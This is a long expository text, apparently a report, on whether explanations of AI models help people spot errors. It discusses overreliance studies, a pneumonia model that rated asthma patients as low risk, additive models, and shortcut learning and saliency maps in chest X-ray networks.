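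In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout of the flat. People in the first two experiments might instead have been influenced by their own guesses about what the model would predict, which were higher among those who could see the formula. The fourth experiment left out this guessing step, and the visible formula still made people worse at correcting the model. The difference largely disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which supports the idea that the formula had overloaded people.

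These participants were not property valuers, and a wrong price had no consequences for them. But a linear formula with two features is about as interpretable as a model can be, and it still did not help them notice a mistake that followed directly from one of its weights.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a task in which explanations did help. Across five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to what people managed alone. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

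The highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept wrong suggestions less often and increased their accuracy. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a suggested solution, but in a large one, following a highlighted line takes far less effort than searching for the way out.

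The format of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers wrote the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent.

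Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *V* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the model is wrong, *V* is the value of avoiding the error and *c* is the cost of the check. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a reliable check earns an average of ten cents per maze at the higher rate of pay and a fifth of a cent at the lower. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes *c* small enough.

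Much of the difference between the experiments comes from whether the explanation lets people check the answer. A highlighted route does, because an unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right. A saliency map over the lungs does not prove that the rating is right, since a model can use the correct part of the image and still reach the wrong rating. If the map highlights the bones, the clinician has good reason to distrust the rating but still has to make the whole diagnosis unaided. Similarly, the visible price formula did not mark the error, so participants had to realise for themselves that a third bathroom adds little to a flat with one bedroom.

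The effort of checking an explanation is probably not the full reason for Jabbour's result, because a doctor can see in a moment that a coloured patch lies outside the lungs. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means. It is also unclear whether doctors would check explanations more or less often in a hospital than in a survey. A wrong diagnosis matters much more in a hospital, which should encourage checking, but a busy doctor has less time for it.

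### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in text that is easy to read but not necessarily easy to check. Researchers at MIT, Columbia and elsewhere studied how such explanations affect skin diagnoses (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*). A version of their preprint appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. A skin model gave each person ten right answers and two wrong ones. Participants saw its answers in one of four formats: with only a confidence score, with a saliency map, with similar images that carried the same diagnosis, or with an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever diagnosis the skin model had given,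 so its text was a post-hoc explanation. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the advice.

| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

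The formats that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if the explanations made people more willing to agree with the model but no better at telling good advice from bad. The language-model text had the best overall result only because people saw five right answers for every wrong one. Assuming they reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the text would leave them worse off than no advice if the model were right less than about 61% of the time. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, one of the researchers, likewise attributes the overall gain to the team's success in training very good models.

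GPT-4V rarely invented a symptom, but it more often cited real warning signs that were faint or only partly present. For one harmless but irregular mole that the model had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist would know how much weight to give that, but a layperson would see in the photograph that it was true and might take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

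The second experiment set a much harder task than the first. 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. The gain was largest with the plain prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the language-model text (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant.

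This test could hardly have shown much harm from bad explanations, because doctors who are right about one case in nine have little accuracy to lose. It is therefore weak evidence that medical training protects doctors from them. By contrast, Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% and lost 11 points. Better evidence for the benefit of training comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Zewe quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

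With the text, the physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the advice was wrong. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a specialist, a benefit that an accuracy score does not measure.

In a more recent experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to decide whether to use a language model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on without leaving the page. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while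 those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

Convenience may have contributed to this. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model linked to its sources and people opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is usually closer to that situation, and may not be able to judge a medical source even after opening it.

### Which explanations help whom

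For people without expertise, the most useful explanations are those that let them confirm the answer themselves, such as a route through a maze or a readable document. Xu and colleagues suggest that showing similar images might be safer for the public than fluent text, because images encourage comparison. In their own experiment, though, when the model was wrong, similar images misled people more than the answer alone did. People who were right only when the model was right had been less accurate to begin with, scoring 65.8% before seeing its advice, against 72.5% for the rest.

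Most of the benefit to doctors seems to come from the prediction itself, and when they see it may matter more than how the system explains it. Among the physicians in the skin study, showing the AI's advice before they had made their own diagnosis raised the share who were right, but only when the AI was right. The increase was largest with language-model text, at 19 points. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis first, and the third experiment with the New York flats also suggests that this helps. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which forcing people to think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but also made them reject more correct advice.

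An explanation can be more useful for examining a model than for making a decision with it. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed a flat that their model would misprice badly, they looked at its weights, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and invented a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants saw the same weights but were trying to price a flat rather than find a fault in the formula.

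## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could tell from a price formula which flats it would misprice. In the 1990s, medical researchers found a more dangerous fault in a pneumonia model in much the same way. They wanted to identify patients whose risk of dying was low enough for them to take antibiotics at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay.

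*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model using the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. Each record contained 46 features, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

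*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced a list of if-then rules. From one of the project's datasets, the method learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, the opposite of what doctors would expect. This happened because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

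The project's most accurate model was a neural network, and the team assumed that it had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma by deleting that feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned, so they decided not to use it. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low risk if they had also received more intensive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

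Caruana and colleagues describe this as a considerable sacrifice, since on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later report on 2,287 other patients. But in that report logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on half as many cases, so something probably went wrong with the larger run that produced the 0.77. A list of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

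Caruana belonged to the original team, but the 1997 evaluation does not mention the asthma rule. The 2015 paper does not report how many asthma patients went to intensive care. The pattern is well established because it reappeared when Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the old records. The proposed reason for it is a plausible medical interpretation.

### Generalized additive models

The new model was a generalized additive model, a type that statisticians developed in the 1980s. It gives each feature its own curve. For example, the height of the age curve at a patient's age shows how much that age adds to or subtracts from the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

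Sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another. In these records, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for some pairs of features, which a reader can view as a coloured grid. The full formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ),

where *p* is the probability of death, *b*₀ is a baseline, *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, and *f*ⱼₖ is the adjustment for a pair. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when death and survival are equally likely and about −2.2 when the risk of death is 10%.

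The training program fits the single-feature curves first, then looks for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model had 56 graphs. It also shifts each graph so that its average over the training patients is zero. An editor can then remove a graph without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

Suppose a 34-year-old with asthma arrives at a hospital that treats patients at home if their risk of death is below 2%. The numbers in this example are invented.

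| Term | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Breathing rate | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate together | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| All other features | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total log-odds | −4.20 | −3.80 | −3.40 |
| Risk of death | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

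This patient would go home under the original model but be admitted under either edited version. However, the editor had to choose the value of +0.40, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home and so could not be used to estimate it.

Caruana and colleagues compared the two additive models with three other methods. They also tested all five on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table shows the AUC for each.

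| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include a neural network, but the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s, according to the abstract of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The model for returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, which makes it much harder to read. Caruana and colleagues therefore explained it one patient at a time, listing the terms that raised that person's risk the most.

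The pneumonia graphs showed other oddities the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

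### Accurate about the past, dangerous for admissions

The asthma pattern was not a mistake about the patients in the records. Caruana points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The model estimates

P(death | *x*, usual care),

where *x* stands for the patient's features. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone needs

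P(death | *x*, treated at home).

For many patients the two may be close, but for people with asthma they could be far apart.

Testing on held-out patients could not reveal this fault, because those patients had received the same care as those in the training data. The asthma pattern would even have improved the model's test score. The case therefore strongly supports the first premise of the safety argument, that ordinary testing misses some faults.

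The pneumonia case gives more qualified support to the second claim, that inspecting a model reveals dangerous patterns. Reading the rule showed what the model had learned, but recognising it as dangerous took medical knowledge and an idea of what had caused the pattern. A reader without either might have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Finding an error by inspection also depends on the pattern being surprising. Suppose intensive treatment had halved the extra risk from diabetes instead of reversing it. The model would still show diabetes as a danger, as doctors would expect, and readers would probably not notice that the effect was too small.

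The researchers already knew that the way the data had been collected could cause a problem. In 1995, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the records covered only hospital patients, so using any model trained on them meant assuming that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and suggested a trial in which only some doctors would have access to a model's advice. These warnings applied to the whole project and did not identify asthma patients as the ones in danger.

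The team might have found the asthma problem without an interpretable model. They could have compared death rates for patients with and without asthma. They could also have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each record, rerun the neural network and seen whether the predicted risk fell. There were 46 features, few enough to check each one this way. Caruana replies to such proposals that people who read an interpretable model don't have to know in advance what to look for. This advantage is greater for combinations of features, which are too numerous to test one by one.

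A different choice of outcome might have removed some of the problem. The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues included patients treated at home, and its bad outcomes included admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, even if the patient survived. A model trained on that outcome would be less likely to rate a patient saved by intensive care as low risk. But to estimate the benefits, the researchers still had to rely on the earlier assumption about how hospital patients would have fared at home. Their neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, but 132 of those 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody could know how they would have fared at home.

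### What an edit can leave behind

Changing the asthma term may not remove all of the effect of asthma patients' better care, because other features in the records carry some of the same information. These include wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of the patient's illnesses that includes asthma. If wheezing and asthma always occurred together, training could split an effect of −0.40 equally between them, and setting the asthma term to zero would remove only half of it. Part of the effect could also end up in a term that pairs asthma with another feature.

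Caruana advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training and edit its term afterwards. If they delete the feature first, the model can learn the same effect from related features, where it is harder to notice and correct. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents an editing tool that shows which other features are common among the cases an edit affects. In its example about house prices, changing the term for high-quality houses would mainly affect newer ones.

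Caruana and colleagues showed that a developer can easily change how their model handles asthma, which is much harder with a neural network. They did not test the edited model on patients or on records of people treated at home, so it is unknown whether the change would have improved admission decisions.

### Rudin's case for understandable models

Caruana and colleagues offered an interpretable model that could replace an opaque one. Rudin argues that developers should generally use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. One reason is that such explanations are sometimes wrong. Another is that decision-makers often know something that is not in the data, and they can combine it with a model's score only if they know what the score already includes. A doctor who learns that a pneumonia patient lives alone needs to know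 whether the score already reflects that.

Rudin argues that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth because, when a dataset allows many different models to predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand. The pneumonia results fit this argument, and so does Rudin's example of a few short rules that predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Understanding a model can also help developers make it more accurate, because they notice errors in the data, correct them and train again. Rudin accepts that finding a good interpretable model can take more computation and expertise. Rudin also proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

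*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends the alternative of using an opaque model and explaining it. In its experiments, an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The researchers then built predictors from the explanations alone, and these came close to the opaque model. On those datasets, developers could keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what an additive model would have shown.

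This is good evidence that explanations can capture most of what a model does, but an explanation could do well on average and still miss a pattern that affects a small group, such as people with asthma. During development, the researchers also caught themselves misreading the output of the post-hoc method LIME in a way that reversed every effect. The same mistake in the pneumonia project would have made asthma appear to raise the network's predicted risk, which would have falsely reassured the doctors.

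### How much accuracy understandable models lose

The evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability varies with the data and with how much effort goes into each model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on data in tables, especially small ones, but less accurate when the outcome depends on many features in combination. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In its designers' tests, it outperformed other interpretable models on nearly every dataset and matched or did slightly worse than XGBoost, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees.

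Broader comparisons are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model with pairwise terms like Caruana's, scored 1292. LightGBM, another opaque method based on trees, scored 1532, so it would be expected to beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about four datasets in five. Both ratings are for tuned versions that combine several models.

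Opaque methods have since improved. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a ranking across 51 datasets in which TabFM, a pretrained network like TabPFN-3, comes first. Its rating is 1883, 400 points above LightGBM's.

Elo ratings measure how often one method beats another, not by how much. *TabArena* also reports that the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average, 14.4% lower than the Explainable Boosting Machine's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. Interpretable models therefore tend to lose some accuracy on tabular data, though not on every dataset. Rudin's claim that the loss is avoidable could still be true, because a general ranking doesn't measure what a team could achieve by spending months on an interpretable model for one problem. But a hospital without such a team may have to choose between the methods in the ranking.

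Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that each percentage-point reduction in hospital admissions among emergency pneumonia patients would save the United States $89 million a year, in 1994 dollars. They concluded that developers should seek the most accurate model possible. Yet in a test on past patients, a model would have scored as more accurate if it rated people with asthma as low risk. Where earlier decisions affected the outcomes in the data, some of an opaque model's extra accuracy may come from patterns that a hospital would not want it to use.

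### Images and text

Additive models work only when the features mean something to a person. A curve for age is informative, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel is not, because the same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next. Caruana accepts that these models perform worse than deep neural networks on images and speech. The same is true of text, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

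For images, Rudin proposes designing neural networks whose reasoning people can follow. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or wing, with typical parts from training photographs and adding up the similarities. People can see which parts it matched, but another neural network computes the similarity, so they may not be able to tell whether it responded to the shape of the wing or to the colour of the sky behind it. Developers of medical image models have the same difficulty, and they usually have no list of terms to read when looking for faults.

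## Chest X-ray models that relied on irrelevant features

A neural network that reads chest X-rays may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the lettering in the corner of the image. Like the pneumonia model's asthma pattern, shortcuts tend to escape ordinary testing, because the test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

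### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. The team trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on new patients. The table shows the AUC for each.

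| Training images | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined patients, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's patients separately. In most of the pairs of sick and healthy patients used to calculate the combined AUC, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

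Another network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Hiding the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

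To test whether differences in pneumonia rates encouraged this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each of the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

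The shortcut made the 0.931 a poor guide to how the network trained on both hospitals' original data would perform elsewhere. That network still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so it was not useless. The Indiana figures are imprecise, however, because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

### COVID-19 models that used markings and posture

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what the networks had learned. Nature Machine Intelligence published their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in 2021.

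Developers had typically taken images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach, combining 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with about 112,000 negative ones from NIH. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding". Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, also distinguishes the COVID-19 images from the others.

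The networks performed very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The team had expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. But these networks also did much worse on images from elsewhere. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, had the same problem.

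Saliency maps then suggested what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the patient's shoulders. To check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so the effect may be smaller in others.

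The team also trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. The COVID-19 networks reliably gave the altered images the opposite classification from the originals.

DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably rarely or never used such models in clinical care, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

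### How a gradient saliency map works

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. At the size Zech and colleagues used, 224 by 224, there are 50,176 of them. The network turns these numbers into a score *S* for a disease. To make the simplest type of saliency map, a program:

1. runs the X-ray through the trained network and selects the score to explain;
2. calculates the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same;
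3. ignores the sign, so that pixels that would raise the score and pixels that would lower it count equally;
4. displays the results as a picture in which larger values are brighter.

The brightness of pixel *i* in the map is therefore

*M*ᵢ = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

The map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which may differ from how much the pixel contributed. If a network took two pixels as input and computed the score *S* = 3*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, the map would show 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, even if the first pixel were completely black (*x*₁ = 0) and so added nothing to the score.

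A small change can also have a very different effect from a large one. If a marker has pushed the score close to its maximum, slightly brightening part of the marker will make little difference, but removing it might reverse the diagnosis. To reduce this problem, DeGrave and colleagues averaged the derivatives over many blends of the X-ray with COVID-negative ones, then weighted them by how much each pixel differed between the images.

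Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image affect the network's output. If it highlights a lung, the network may be responding to pneumonia or to the contrast settings of a particular scanner. Each map also describes only one image. Janizek warns that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only when people look at many.

### Scrambling the model to test the map

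Some saliency maps look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network matched over 95% of the shuffled labels in training but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

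Randomising the network's weights changed the plain gradient maps and those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, produced almost the same map after randomisation. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Two other methods gave mixed results. They multiply the derivatives by the image, so a bird's outline remained visible after the team randomised several layers, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

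*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the weight test. The original failures may therefore be weaker evidence against the method than they seemed. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is useful, because a map can depend on the model without helping anyone find a fault.

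### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in images to test whether explanations help people find a fault in a network. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed arthritis from knee X-rays and identified dog breeds. For example, they put the hospital tag "MGH" on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its prediction to that age group for more than 85% of them, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

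They then measured how similar the maps were on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |
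| Faulty and sound networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

A developer who suspected that the network relied on the tag could have confirmed it by making maps of tagged images. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, which could cause a false alarm. On untagged images, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks. The gradient maps differed more, but a developer would not normally have a sound network for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the maps revealed it reliably.

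The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The median rating for faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation, which suggests that the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Telling participants about possible shortcuts lowered the median to 2 for only one type, TCAV. This method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, so the user must already have thought of the shortcut.

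*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and is more hopeful that some can. A person would probably still struggle to recognise a shortcut that is invisible to them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it.

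Saliency maps therefore seem to lack most of the advantage Caruana saw in readable models, which is that people don't have to know in advance what to look for.

### Maps compared with other tests

Researchers in both X-ray studies found the first sign of trouble without a saliency map. DeGrave and colleagues suspected the COVID-19 models because of how developers had assembled the data, and tests on images from other hospitals supported their suspicion. They then used saliency maps to help choose which parts of the image to edit, and the edits confirmed the cause. Zech and colleagues established the effect of pneumonia rates without a map. They also found that a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and they discovered why by looking at the images. The departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency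 department's images had inverted colours.

Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. A common example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Testing the two groups separately exposes this problem only if the drain labels are right. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images that a program had labelled as having no drain and saw a drain in three.

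A model with a good AUC at a new hospital can also miss most of the patients it should flag. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from NIH and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network was still good at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the alarm threshold chosen for NIH, it detected only 0.8% of the patients with fluid, compared with 42.4% at NIH. As with the sepsis warnings, a hospital would have to test the threshold on its own patients.

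The same experiment, which covered 303,768 decisions by each network, tested whether maps could warn a doctor that a particular result was wrong. These maps had passed the 2018 test with random weights. Where radiologists had also marked the disease, the better network's Grad-CAM map peaked in the right area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' marks. Chapagai and colleagues also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the better network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half of these findings with the most concentrated maps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half the network was most confident about reduced it to 42.1%. Adding the map measure to a warning system based on confidence improved its AUC by at most 0.011.

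Altering images tests this more directly, because researchers can see whether a model's answer changes. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to healthy X-rays. All four of the existing models they tested also changed their scores for other diseases. But some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the generator often enlarged the heart when the team had asked for something else.

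Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models that answer written questions about X-rays. When they replaced an X-ray with one that called for the opposite answer, four systems kept about half of the answers that had been correct for the original. A model given only the questions scored 55.3%, better than two of the systems that were also given the images.

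Researchers can also examine a network's components. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which areas of an image to draw on. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found one that focused on the top-left corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the lettering there, its attention shifted toward the lungs. But when they switched the head off in a diagnostic model, the predictions changed no more often for those 123 images than for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, and that inspecting a model can reveal problems that testing cannot. Another possible explanation is that the lettering hardly affected the diagnosis. Painting over it and checking whether the diagnosis changed would help settle this.

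### Repairing the models

Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had little effect, while better data had a sizeable one (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). Janizek and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment supports this, since the network trained on data with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals did better in Indiana than the one trained on very unequal rates. But the equal-rate network scored much lower at the original hospitals, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

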